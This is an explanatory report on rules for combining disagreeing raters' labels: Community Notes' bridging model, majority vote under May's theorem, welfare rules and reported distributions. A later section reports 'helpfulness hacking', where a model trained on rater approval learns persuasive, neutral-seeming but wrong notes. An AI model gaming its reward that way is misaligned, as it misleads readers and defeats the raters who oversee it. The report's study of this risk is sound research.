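# Combining the judgments of raters who disagree: cross-faction agreement, majority vote, welfare rules and reported distributions

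## Contested labels and the rules for combining them

Companies that build AI language models rely on people to judge what the models write. These raters mark an answer as acceptable or not, score it on a scale, or compare it with another answer, and the developer turns their judgments into a label for the answer. Developers use the labels to train the model towards well-rated answers and to test the finished product. Social media companies collect similar judgments about posts. Raters often disagree about the same item, and the company then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning their judgments into one result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, covers such rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to the whole process of building a model, from the decision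 to build it at all to the choice of training objective. It identifies labelling as one of the points where preferences conflict and a collective decision is needed.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to judge AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues. Each participant chose a side on four issues (for abortion, whether it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases), read one AI answer per issue, and rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a five-step scale. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1 and averaged them by side. Across the 20 issues, answers that argued for only one side scored about 0.75 among people on that side and just under 0.5 among people on the other. A balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 among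 the more conservative participants and 0.69 among the more liberal. The balanced answer did less well on abortion, where approval among conservatives was 26% lower than for an answer that took their side. Stray and colleagues attributed drops of this size to people who objected to seeing the other side at all, such as a participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

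These people understood the answer but wanted different things from it, so longer instructions would not have made them agree. A label is contested when informed raters keep disagreeing about it at least partly because their values or outlooks differ.

### Contested and noisy labels

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistical models to distinguish noisy labels from contested ones. In the first model, item *j* has one true label μ*ⱼ*, and a rater records μ*ⱼ* plus an error that depends on the item's difficulty, the rater's standing tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. In the paper's fact-checking examples, a rater who accepts in one session that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it in the next, has had a lapse, while a rater who rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures in both sessions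 lacks medical knowledge. Both claims still have a right answer to recover. In the second model, each rater has their own true label for the item, so averaging over raters produces a compromise rather than recovering a label that already existed.

Collecting more ratings can help tell the two situations apart, because lapses average out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), in which disagreement persisted as more ratings came in. That rules out lapses as the whole explanation but doesn't rule out ignorance, because the rater without medical knowledge could keep rejecting the vitamin D claim indefinitely. So someone also has to look at the reasons behind the labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid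 reason. Better training or clearer guidelines can often remove such errors, but variation that comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity cannot and should not be removed. This test is weaker on moral questions, because the two sides may also disagree about which reasons are valid.

Raters who persistently disagree often belong to different social groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites earlier work finding that disagreement about offensiveness, politeness and toxicity correlates with raters' gender, race, age and region. A faction is a group of raters whose judgments tend to correlate across many items, whether a researcher named the group in advance or inferred it from the ratings. Any method that measures a rater's competence by closeness to the consensus will make members of a small faction look incompetent, and their valid labels may drop out of the data.

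*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two public sets of training data in which people compared pairs of answers to mostly everyday requests. Raters split on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. When the researchers coded split pairs by hand, the most common cause was that some raters wanted longer, more detailed answers than others, which played a part in 38% of the splits in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Differences over safety accounted for 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. Most of these labels are therefore only mildly contested. A preference for short answers need not go with any other opinion, so many of the splits may involve no factions, and evidence about them does not carry over directly to disputes over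 abortion or gun control.

### Three tasks and five families of rule

People who argue about aggregation rules often have different tasks in mind. One task is to choose among several candidates, which requires only a ranking. For example, the Habermas Machine uses language models to draft statements for a divided group. It then selects one by the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). This method selects a statement even if nobody likes that statement much.

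Combined ratings can also be used to accept or reject a single item. This requires a threshold and a decision about what happens to items that fall below it. For example, Community Notes, the programme through which users of X add context to posts, shows a note only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful.

The remaining task is to produce a graded reward for training, which requires the distances between answers as well as their order. Developers train a separate reward model on raters' past choices to predict how good an answer is, then train the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is logistic(*r*_A − *r*_B), where the *r*'s are the rewards and the logistic function turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when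 the rewards are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens.

A rule can therefore pick a sensible winner and still produce a misleading reward. Standard practice is to combine the raters' labels by majority vote before training, and Zhang and colleagues measured whether reward models reflect the disagreement. One of their models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, placed the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when no rater opposed the majority's choice. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points. A language model trained on such rewards is pushed towards the winner almost equally strongly in both cases.

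There are five families of rules for handling disagreement among raters. Bridging rules score an item by the approval it gets from raters who usually disagree with each other. Majority rules give every rater one vote and choose the judgment with the most votes. Accuracy rules treat the votes as evidence of a right answer; a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, for instance, estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. Welfare rules treat ratings as benefits to the raters and choose the option that scores best for the group under some formula, such as the highest average. The last approach is to report the share of raters who gave each judgment, known as a soft label, without choosing a winner.

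### One set of raters, three winners

The choice of rule would hardly matter for the averages that Stray and colleagues report. With two sides of equal size, the balanced answer has a mean score of 0.685, against 0.61 for either one-sided answer, and it also has the highest score from the side that likes it less. A one-sided answer would overtake it on the overall mean only if about 78% of the raters belonged to the side it favoured. The rules lead to different choices when no single answer is best on both measures.

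Suppose that 100 raters, 70 in faction A and 30 in faction B, say whether they approve of three candidate answers to a divisive moral question. Answer X suits A and offends B. Answer Y gets the same moderate approval rate from both factions. Everyone in B and a minority of A approve of answer Z. The figures for Y and Z follow Blair and colleagues' example in *The Structure of Bridging*, which has no equivalent of X.

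| Answer | Approve in A | Approve in B | Total approval | Minimum group approval | Product of group approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 63 of 70 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | **66** | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Y | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 60 | **0.60** | 0.36 |
| Z | 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 60 | 0.43 | **0.43** |

Total approval is the number of raters who approve, whatever their faction. X has the highest total, with 66 approvals against 60 for each of the other two. A welfare rule that counted each approval as one unit of benefit and chose the highest average benefit would also pick X.

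Minimum group approval is the lower of the two factions' approval rates, and Y has the highest, at 0.60. Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, ranks statements this way. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) did the same in their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and call the method max-min agreement in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*.

The product of group approvals multiplies the two factions' approval rates. Polis, a platform on which participants vote on each other's statements, uses this score, which puts Z first with 0.43. This result is less intuitive, since 40 of the 70 people in the larger faction do not approve of Z. The product is the share of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs of one member of A and one member of B in which both people approve. Z has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, Y has 42 × 18 = 756, and X has 63 × 3 = 189. For a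 fixed number of approvers, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each faction, whereas minimum group approval is highest when the *rates* are equal. Either score could reasonably be called a measure of "bridging", but the product ranks Z above Y and minimum group approval ranks Y above Z.

A reported distribution gives only the approval rates, so whoever receives it still has to choose an answer. An accuracy rule cannot be applied to these totals without an assumption about how reliable the raters are. The outcome changes again if the task is to give each answer a simple yes or no. All three answers then pass by majority approval among the 100 raters, but only Y has majority approval in both factions.

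Choosing any rule means answering three questions, whether or not its designers state them. The first is whether the unit is the person or the faction. Total approval can ignore factions, because an approval from B counts as much as one from A. Under the two group scores, one more approval in B raises that faction's rate by 3.3 percentage points, while one more in A raises its rate by only 1.4. The group scores also require someone to decide where the line between A and B runs.

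How much does a low score count? Blair and colleagues study a family of formulas in which this is a dial. With approval rates *a* and *b* in the two factions, the score in the example is

(0.7*a*ᵖ + 0.3*b*ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the share of all raters who approve. As *p* falls, the lower rate counts for more, and at minus infinity only the lower rate counts. X scores highest from *p* = 1 down to about 0.63, Y scores highest at every lower value, and Z never does. The formula weights each faction by its size and, for a given total, gives equal rates the highest score. Z's win under the product therefore depends on counting the two factions equally, although one is more than twice as large as the other.

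A rule that requires a minimum score from both sides needs a default for when no option passes. In the study by Stray and colleagues, all 20 issues had some answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but average scores on either side rarely exceeded 0.70. A required score of 0.60 would leave an acceptable answer on every issue, while one much above 0.70 would leave few or none. On Community Notes, a note that falls short stays hidden and the post appears without it. A chatbot has no equivalent default, because the user is waiting for a reply and raters can also disagree about a refusal.

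## The case for agreement across factions

A feed that ranks posts by clicks, replies and shares gives writers a reason to provoke, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Counting approvals instead lets a large faction pass whatever it likes. Advocates of bridging want to reward writers for winning over both sides. They want opponents to understand and trust each other enough to argue productively, even if they still disagree.

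The best-known attempt is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues set out the reasoning of the company team that built it in *Birdwatch* (2022). The system at first recommended a note when at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this rule, since the group needed only enough accounts voting the same way. Under a bridging rule, more votes from the same side should add little, and the group would also have to persuade some of its opponents.

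Wojcik and colleagues also expected bridging to earn wider trust. They cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans in the United States thought that professional fact-checkers favour one side. It is harder to suspect a note of bias when people on both sides have endorsed it. An opponent's approval is also better evidence than an ally's, because an ally may just like the conclusion.

Readers can disregard a well-sourced note because they find its wording combative. A badly sourced note can still succeed with readers who already share its assumptions. Requiring approval from both sides gives writers a reason to avoid both faults that they would not have if they needed only their allies' approval.

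This argument works only if some people on each side can agree. Wojcik and colleagues conceded that the method might fail on the most contentious topics and, in an extreme case, find good notes only on trivial ones. But they reported that in practice it had found good notes on disputed political and health questions.

### How Community Notes estimates viewpoint and helpfulness

The model starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. In the 2022 version, a cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and is empty if the rater never rated it. Most cells are empty. After 45 weeks of the pilot, 7,544 raters had rated 15,368 notes, but half of the notes had 4 ratings or fewer. The team therefore used only notes with at least 5 ratings and raters with at least 10.

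The model predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The global mean μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater intercept *i*ᵤ is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one. The rater factor *f*ᵤ places the rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor *f*ₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the bridging score, the part of a note's helpfulness ratings that viewpoints and leniency do not explain.

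Suppose μ = 0.3, the rater intercept is 0.1, the note intercept is 0.2 and the note factor is 0.5. A rater with factor +0.8 gets a predicted rating of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0. An equally lenient rater with factor −0.8 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the model, this gap of 0.8 comes from viewpoint and does not affect the note's score.

The program receives no data on which party each rater supports. It estimates the intercepts and factors together by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar factors. The positive end of the scale has no fixed political meaning, because reversing the sign of every factor leaves the predictions unchanged.

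The program also penalises large values, a technique called regularisation. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty on an intercept is therefore five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, so the program uses viewpoint to explain as much as it can before it attributes general appeal to a note.

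Suppose only raters with factor +1 have seen a note, and they rate it 0.6 higher than μ and their own leniency predict. The note intercept *i* and the note factor *f* must together account for the 0.6. Minimising the penalty 0.15*i*² + 0.03*f*² with *i* + *f* = 0.6 gives *i* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.5, so only a sixth of the enthusiasm counts towards the note's score. If raters with factor −1 are just as enthusiastic, viewpoint can't explain the high ratings, because a positive note factor would lower the predicted ratings for this second group. The intercept then rises towards 0.6.

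When a rater's factor is zero, the model cannot attribute any of that person's enthusiasm to viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps a new rater's factor near zero until that person has rated enough notes. The model therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters' ratings affect a note's score most.

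The 2022 system ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it gave notes provisional labels and dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poorly rated notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. The second run produced the final scores, which therefore came from raters selected partly for agreeing with the results of the first.

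Within that group, every rater has equal influence on a note's score after the model adjusts for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after the same adjustment, track the estimated quality of notes. On high-traffic notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so this result shows that scores settle faster, not that they are right.

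### The score with two factions

A simplified case makes it clearer what the note intercept measures. Let every member of faction A have factor +1 and every member of faction B have factor −1. Ignore the penalties, and set μ and the rater intercepts to zero. If a share *a* of A's raters and a share *b* of B's raters find a note helpful, the best fit satisfies

*i* + *f* = *a* and *i* − *f* = *b*.

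Adding the two equations gives *i* = (*a* + *b*)/2, so the note intercept is the midpoint of the two factions' mean ratings. The number of raters in each faction makes no difference, because the two unknowns can match both means exactly.

A note with 100% approval in one faction and 20% in the other therefore scores 0.60, the same as a note with 60% in both. In the earlier example with 70 raters in A and 30 in B, answer Z scores 0.71, Y scores 0.60 and X scores 0.50. The product of group approvals gave the same order. X had the most approvals overall but comes last because the midpoint counts the two factions equally.

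The midpoint is still an average, so enthusiasm on one side can make up for dislike on the other. Either faction can veto a note only when the platform requires a high score. For a note to reach a midpoint of *t*, the less favourable faction's approval must be at least 2*t* − 1, because the other faction's cannot exceed 100%. With *t* = 0.9, that faction's approval must be at least 80%. With *t* = 0.6, 20% is enough, and at 0.5 or below a note can pass with no support from one side.

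In 2022, Birdwatch showed a note only if its intercept was at least 0.40. The intercept is measured from μ, so with rater intercepts still at zero, the midpoint must be at least μ + 0.40. Even if everyone in the more favourable faction rates the note helpful, the other faction must reach 2μ − 0.2. If μ is 0.1, that faction cannot block the note, but if μ is 0.4, at least 60% of it must rate the note helpful. The same published threshold is therefore stricter when raters are more generous in general.

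The real model has to learn the rater factors, which weakens the result that faction size does not matter. Adding a constant *c* to every rater's factor and subtracting *c* × *f*ₙ from every note's intercept leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. The ratings alone therefore do not determine where zero lies on the scale of viewpoints. A note's intercept is the predicted rating from someone at zero, after allowing for μ and leniency, so moving zero changes the scores.

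The penalties determine where zero falls on the rater scale. Taken alone, the penalty on rater factors is smallest when zero is at the average rater. With 70 raters in A, 30 in B and a distance of 2 between the factions, A is then at +0.6 and B at −1.4, and the note intercept is 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. This is the share of all raters who approve, so X wins, although the same ratings put Z first when zero was halfway between the factions. The heavier penalty on note intercepts pulls zero to wherever those intercepts are smallest overall, which depends on the mix of notes. How well the model resists a large faction therefore depends partly on the data, and the formula alone does not guarantee it.

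Real raters also fall along a continuous scale, with many near the middle, and the 2022 model had only one scale. Adding a second reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073.

### What a note must pass

Under the 2022 thresholds, a note with an intercept of 0.40 or more became "currently rated helpful" and could appear under the post. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or less became "currently rated not helpful", and any note in between stayed at "needs more ratings". The team set the threshold for helpful notes high because it considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

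X has since added other rules around the score, according to its March 2025 documentation (X Community Notes, 2025). X runs several versions of the model on different subsets of the ratings, including separate versions for particular topics and for regions where the programme is well established. A note faces a higher threshold if more raters mark it as incorrect than the model predicted for those raters. Every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes, which X can extend by up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status as more ratings come in.

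One of the 2025 additions uses the midpoint. X marks a note as not helpful if it has at least three raters on each side of zero, the mean rating on each side is 0.4 or less, and the midpoint of the two means is 0.3 or less. Means of 0.4 and 0.2 meet this test. Means of 0.6 and 0 have the same midpoint but fail it because one side is above 0.4.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, describes a further check that holds back notes that might otherwise pass if their early ratings are sharply polarised. A note can have dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still remain at "needs more ratings" if the support comes mainly from one side. This check supplies some of the veto power that an average does not provide. It also means that the behaviour of Community Notes is not evidence about the note intercept alone.

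Other platforms have changed the design more. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that the company began with X's published algorithm, then moved to separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", which it combines into one score. Meta's *Community Notes* page still describes the aim as agreement among contributors who normally disagree. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

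### The Birdwatch experiment

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the notes the model chose would help people outside the programme. They recruited Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors and showed them posts that contributors had annotated. A control group saw the posts alone, while a treatment group saw them with the notes. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a statement summarising the post's main claim. A separate group also saw the notes and rated how helpful they were.

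The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and covered 38 notes, each ranked in the top 20% by at least one of eight candidate ranking methods. The researchers compared the notes that the bridging model chose with the whole set and with those that passed the old 84% rule. People who saw a note were 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who did not, both across all the notes and for those that passed the old rule. For notes that the bridging model chose, the figure was 41%.

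Respondents also found the bridging model's notes more helpful, with a gain over the baselines of about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. This is the most direct support for the claim about trust, because the gain was larger in the group that had been harder to please.

The comparison with the 84% rule has two weaknesses. First, the team used the December survey to choose among the eight methods, so the winner's 41% is probably partly luck. In April 2022, a new survey of 15,935 people, with 46 new notes, found a reduction of about 26% for notes that the chosen model selected. That survey did not include the old rule, so it cannot show how much of the original gap would have remained. Second, unlike the old rule, the model also corrects for lenient raters and gives less credit to notes with few ratings. Either correction might improve the selection even if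 raters had no factions.

The April results support the claim that the notes inform people on both sides. The share of respondents who strongly disagreed with the post's claim was 29% without a note and 44% with one, and the effect of notes did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Agreement among the contributors had reduced the partisan gap in opinions of the notes themselves, but nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

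The measured effect of the notes depended on the wording of the survey question. When the researchers asked whether the post was *accurate*, instead of whether respondents agreed with its claim, they found no significant effect. They suspect that some people accept a correction and still call a post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. A study that relied on accuracy ratings could therefore miss a real change in belief.

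### Effects on sharing and trust

Twitter then tested notes during ordinary use of the site by randomly choosing which users would see them. Those who saw a note under a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effect was larger than the measured one because the company sometimes misidentified who had seen a note.

Research on the full programme supports the same conclusion. Goyal and colleagues cite studies finding that notes reduce engagement with misinformation and make authors more likely to retract misleading posts. They also cite evidence that people across party lines trust notes more than labels written by the platform.

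These findings are good evidence for showing notes but weaker evidence for choosing them by bridging. The sharing experiment compared notes with no notes, so an equally informative note chosen by majority vote might have had the same effect. Notes and platform labels differ in author and wording as well as in how they are selected, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of selection. Only the December 2021 survey compared notes chosen in different ways, so it matters more than its size would suggest.

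### Using the score to train a language model

A score that predicts broad approval could also serve as a reward for a model that writes notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. They propose that both language models and people write notes, but that only people rate them.

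The proposed reward model would use the public record of notes and ratings to predict how various types of rater would rate a new draft, rather than predict a single preference. The developer would combine those predicted ratings into an expected note intercept and use it as the reward.

The score has a different effect as a reward than as a display rule. A note on X has to clear a threshold, and a high threshold requires some approval from both factions. A reward has no threshold. With two factions, a draft with predicted approval of 100% and 20% earns as much as one with 60% and 60%, and five more points of approval are worth the same from either side. The discount for one-sided ratings also disappears, because the reward model can predict ratings from both factions for every draft. Strong optimisation would offset some of this, because once one faction's approval is close to 100%, the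 writer can improve its reward only by winning over the other. A developer who wanted a veto earlier in training would have to add one, such as a penalty when either side's predicted approval falls below a set level.

Li and colleagues worry more about what happens if the method succeeds. Raters judge helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy, so a model that maximises their ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. The researchers call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot.

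They also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to produce bland, "optimally inoffensive" writing. The same pressure that discourages insults can also discourage a blunt statement that one side would dislike, even when that statement would be more useful.

They suggest countering blandness with an additional reward for notes that are new in style, framing or the research behind them, with human-written notes as examples. To counter persuasive errors, they suggest AI tools that help raters check claims. In one version, one AI system argues against a note and looks for counter-evidence, another defends it, and the human rater decides between them. They also suggest adjusting the scoring model if polished AI writing starts to count for too much.

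The two remedies can conflict. Rewarding novelty encourages the writer to try new ways of being persuasive as well as clear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checking tools can make the same mistakes as the writers, so a shared error could go undetected. Having people rate the notes preserves their authority over what appears, but a persuasive note would mislead those same people.

### AI-written notes since 2025

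X opened Community Notes to AI writers in late 2025. R Street examined the public data from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. A tracker run by Indicator, an online publication, has put the AI share of helpful notes at about 22.9% on a seven-day average, with peaks of 31%.

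The higher rate does not prove that AI systems write better notes, since people and AI writers cover different posts. AI accounts can submit notes only on posts that they classify as misleading, and they largely avoid the cryptocurrency spam that human writers often flag. R Street also reports that 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict succeeded, against 68.5% of human notes. That calculation leaves out the notes that failed to bridge factions, which the polarisation gate held back. The share of all notes that were shown is therefore a better guide.

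*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a single AI writer, found the opposite. X showed 13.07% of the AI writer's notes and 18.02% of human notes. Raters also rejected fewer of the AI notes as not helpful (1.12% against 4.13%). A cautious style could produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of ratings, because the AI writer submitted its notes later and fewer people rated them. Average helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.25 for the AI notes and 0.24 for the human ones.

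X now uses community feedback to train AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the Community Writer, which the community guides through its requests and through the training of the underlying model. According to the paper, AI writers supported 86.0% growth in the number of notes shown broadly on X, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note. X has adopted the general idea of learning from the community, although ratings can guide training without the exact reward that Li and colleagues proposed.

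They also feared that people would lose interest in writing once AI notes became common, but R Street found in early data that human output stayed at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. They also worried that AI notes would exhaust the raters. Counting ratings spent on unsuccessful notes, each AI note that X showed took 304 ratings, while each human one took 908. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone, and most often criticised them as unnecessary.

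None of these figures can rule out helpfulness hacking. A writer trained to produce notes that raters approve of should reach a high display rate whether it has learned to inform or to persuade them. Telling the two apart requires an accuracy check that does not rely on the same ratings.

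## The case for majority vote

The main argument for majority vote is about its procedure, whereas supporters of bridging defend bridging by its results, such as notes that people on both sides find helpful. When a disagreement has no right answer, a developer who settles it has to overrule somebody. Majority vote does this without favouring any rater or either option. The argument does not depend on the majority being right, a question the jury theorem addresses separately.

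### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May put the argument in exact form in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He considered a group choosing between two options, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", or answer A and answer B. Each member votes for one option or abstains, and the result is a win for one option or a tie. May set four conditions for a fair rule. Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title, gives for each condition a rule that breaks only that condition.

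| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every pattern of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie | Majority vote that adopts both options when the votes are level |
| Equal treatment of raters (anonymity) | The result stays the same when raters exchange votes | Majority vote in which one rater's vote counts twice |
| Equal treatment of options (neutrality) | When every rater switches sides, the result switches too | One particular option needs more than twice as many votes as the other |
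| Positive responsiveness | When an option is level or ahead and one rater moves towards it, it wins | A tie unless all the raters agree |

May proved that simple majority vote satisfies all four conditions and that no other rule does. Because raters are interchangeable, only the vote totals can matter. Suppose the totals are 3 to 3 and a rule that satisfies the conditions picks A. If all six raters switch sides, the totals are still 3 to 3, so the rule must still pick A, but equal treatment of options now requires B. This is a contradiction, so equal totals must give a tie. Now let a seventh rater, who had abstained, vote for A. Responsiveness then requires a win for A, and further votes for A cannot change that. Any lead for A is enough, and the same reasoning applies to B.

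Anyone who rejects majority vote between two options must therefore reject one of the conditions. Equal treatment of options is hard to dispute when A and B are two answers shown to the rater in an arbitrary order. It is easier to dispute when the question is whether to show a note, because showing a bad note and withholding a good one may not be equally harmful. Bachmann and colleagues question equal treatment of raters, since an AI system may affect some people much more than others. They also point out that a system can treat everybody equally by ignoring everybody. Some developers already treat raters unequally by giving more weight to those they estimate to be reliable.

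### The odds for a single rater

A second argument concerns the individual voter. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. A member who does not know which proposals will come up or who will side with her can be disappointed in two ways, by supporting a proposal that fails or by opposing one that passes. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority is the only rule that minimizes the chance of such disappointments.

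In the simplest version, each member is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. In a group of five, a member gets the outcome she wants 69% of the time if a proposal needs three votes to pass, 62.5% if it needs four and 53% if it needs all five. Unanimity lets her block any proposal she opposes, but a proposal she supports passes only if all four other members support it too.

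On any single question, majority vote gives as many raters as possible what they want, so no rule can do better for a rater picked at random. This holds even when raters vote in factions, though a particular rater may then lose far more often than average.

The result also depends on an unwanted note being as bad for each opponent as a missing note is for each supporter. Suppose instead that it is *w* times as bad. The platform then minimises total harm by showing a note only when its share of supporters exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). A simple majority is best at *w* = 1 and a two-thirds majority at *w* = 2. Birdwatch's original requirement of 84% "helpful" ratings would be best at *w* = 5.25. A high threshold can therefore be reasonable, but whoever sets one is assuming that an unwanted note harms an opponent more than a missing note harms a supporter.

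Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare rules under which nobody gains by misreporting a preference. They judge each rule by how well each person can expect to do before knowing her own preference. Majority vote does best in many settings, but in some where people's preferences are correlated, another rule is better for everyone.

### Bridging under May's conditions

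A bridging score with a threshold gives a definite result for each set of ratings, but it can favor the default option. Suppose a platform shows a note only if the midpoint of the two factions' approval rates is at least 0.70. If 60% of each faction wants the note, the midpoint is 0.60 and the note stays hidden, even though most members of both factions want it shown. If every rater reverses their judgment, the midpoint is 0.40 and the note still stays hidden.

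The threshold causes this bias, not the use of factions. When raters choose between two answers, a developer can pick the one with the higher midpoint. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.50, so if every rater switched their vote, the other answer would win.

A more serious difficulty is that bridging can treat raters unequally. As Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes, an ordinary supermajority rule treats them equally because the decision does not depend on who cast which vote. Under bridging, it can. Suppose faction A has 70 raters, faction B has 30, and the threshold is 0.50. If 46 members of A and 10 of B approve of an item, the midpoint of the two approval rates is 0.495 and the item fails. If one approving member of A then swaps votes with one disapproving member of B, the approvals become 45 and 11, the midpoint rises to 0.505 and the item passes, although the total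 is still 56. The result changes because a single vote counts for more in the smaller faction.

A supporter of bridging can reply that the formula does not favour particular people. If two raters swapped their entire rating histories, including their votes on this item, they would also swap factions, and every score would stay the same. The item's score could change, however, if they swapped only their votes on it.

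Whether that is equal enough depends on what the votes are for. If they are evidence of how widely a note appeals, the fiftieth approval from one faction adds little, so it makes sense to give the other faction's votes more weight. But if each vote is a person's claim to have her wishes counted, a member of A can object that her vote counts for less only because many other people agree with her.

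The Community Notes model can also violate responsiveness. Suppose three raters with factors 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 rate a note, and only the middle one finds it helpful. With the rater factors held fixed, μ and the rater intercepts set to zero, and the penalties ignored, the line that best fits the three ratings is flat and the note intercept is 0.33. If the rater at 1.0 changes her rating to "helpful", the line slopes upwards and the note intercept falls to −0.08. The extra approval lowers the score because the note's appeal now looks like an effect of viewpoint. This requires a lopsided set of raters and does not happen when their factors average zero.

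### Who benefits from a veto

People often defend thresholds above one half as a way to protect minorities. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. A higher threshold makes the existing outcome harder to change, which protects a minority that likes that outcome but hurts one that dislikes it.

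Suppose eight people form three groups with different aims, two groups of three and one of two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it together, so the group of two is as useful an ally as the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups must agree and their votes are enough, so the smallest group loses its bargaining power. If it needs seven, it must have support from all three groups, so any group that prefers the existing arrangement can keep it.

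Under Community Notes, a post has no note by default, so a high threshold for adding one helps those who want the post to stand unchallenged, including its author. If the post spreads a falsehood about a small group, the lack of a note harms that group. The Birdwatch team may be right that a bad note is worse than a missing one, but that is a judgment about notes and does not show that the threshold protects minorities in general.

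*When Should the Majority Rule?* separates rules that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from rules that protect the interests of a losing side, such as the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block legislation. A developer could likewise forbid answers that threaten or demean people, whatever the vote, and let a majority decide the rest without giving any faction a general veto.

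The American politician John C. Calhoun developed a theory of the cross-faction veto in the 1840s. In *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his political writings, he distinguishes a numerical majority, which counts votes across the whole community, from a *concurrent majority*, which requires the consent of a majority within each major interest. A concurrent majority is what this report calls minimum group approval, with a threshold of one half. In the earlier example with 70 and 30 raters, only answer Y would pass.

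Calhoun argued that a ruling majority has the same motives as a king to exploit the rest of the community. Written limits on its power would not restrain it, because the majority would also control how officials interpreted them. If each interest had a veto, they would all have to compromise to keep the government running. Calhoun thought they would do so because the alternative was anarchy, which he called the greatest of evils.

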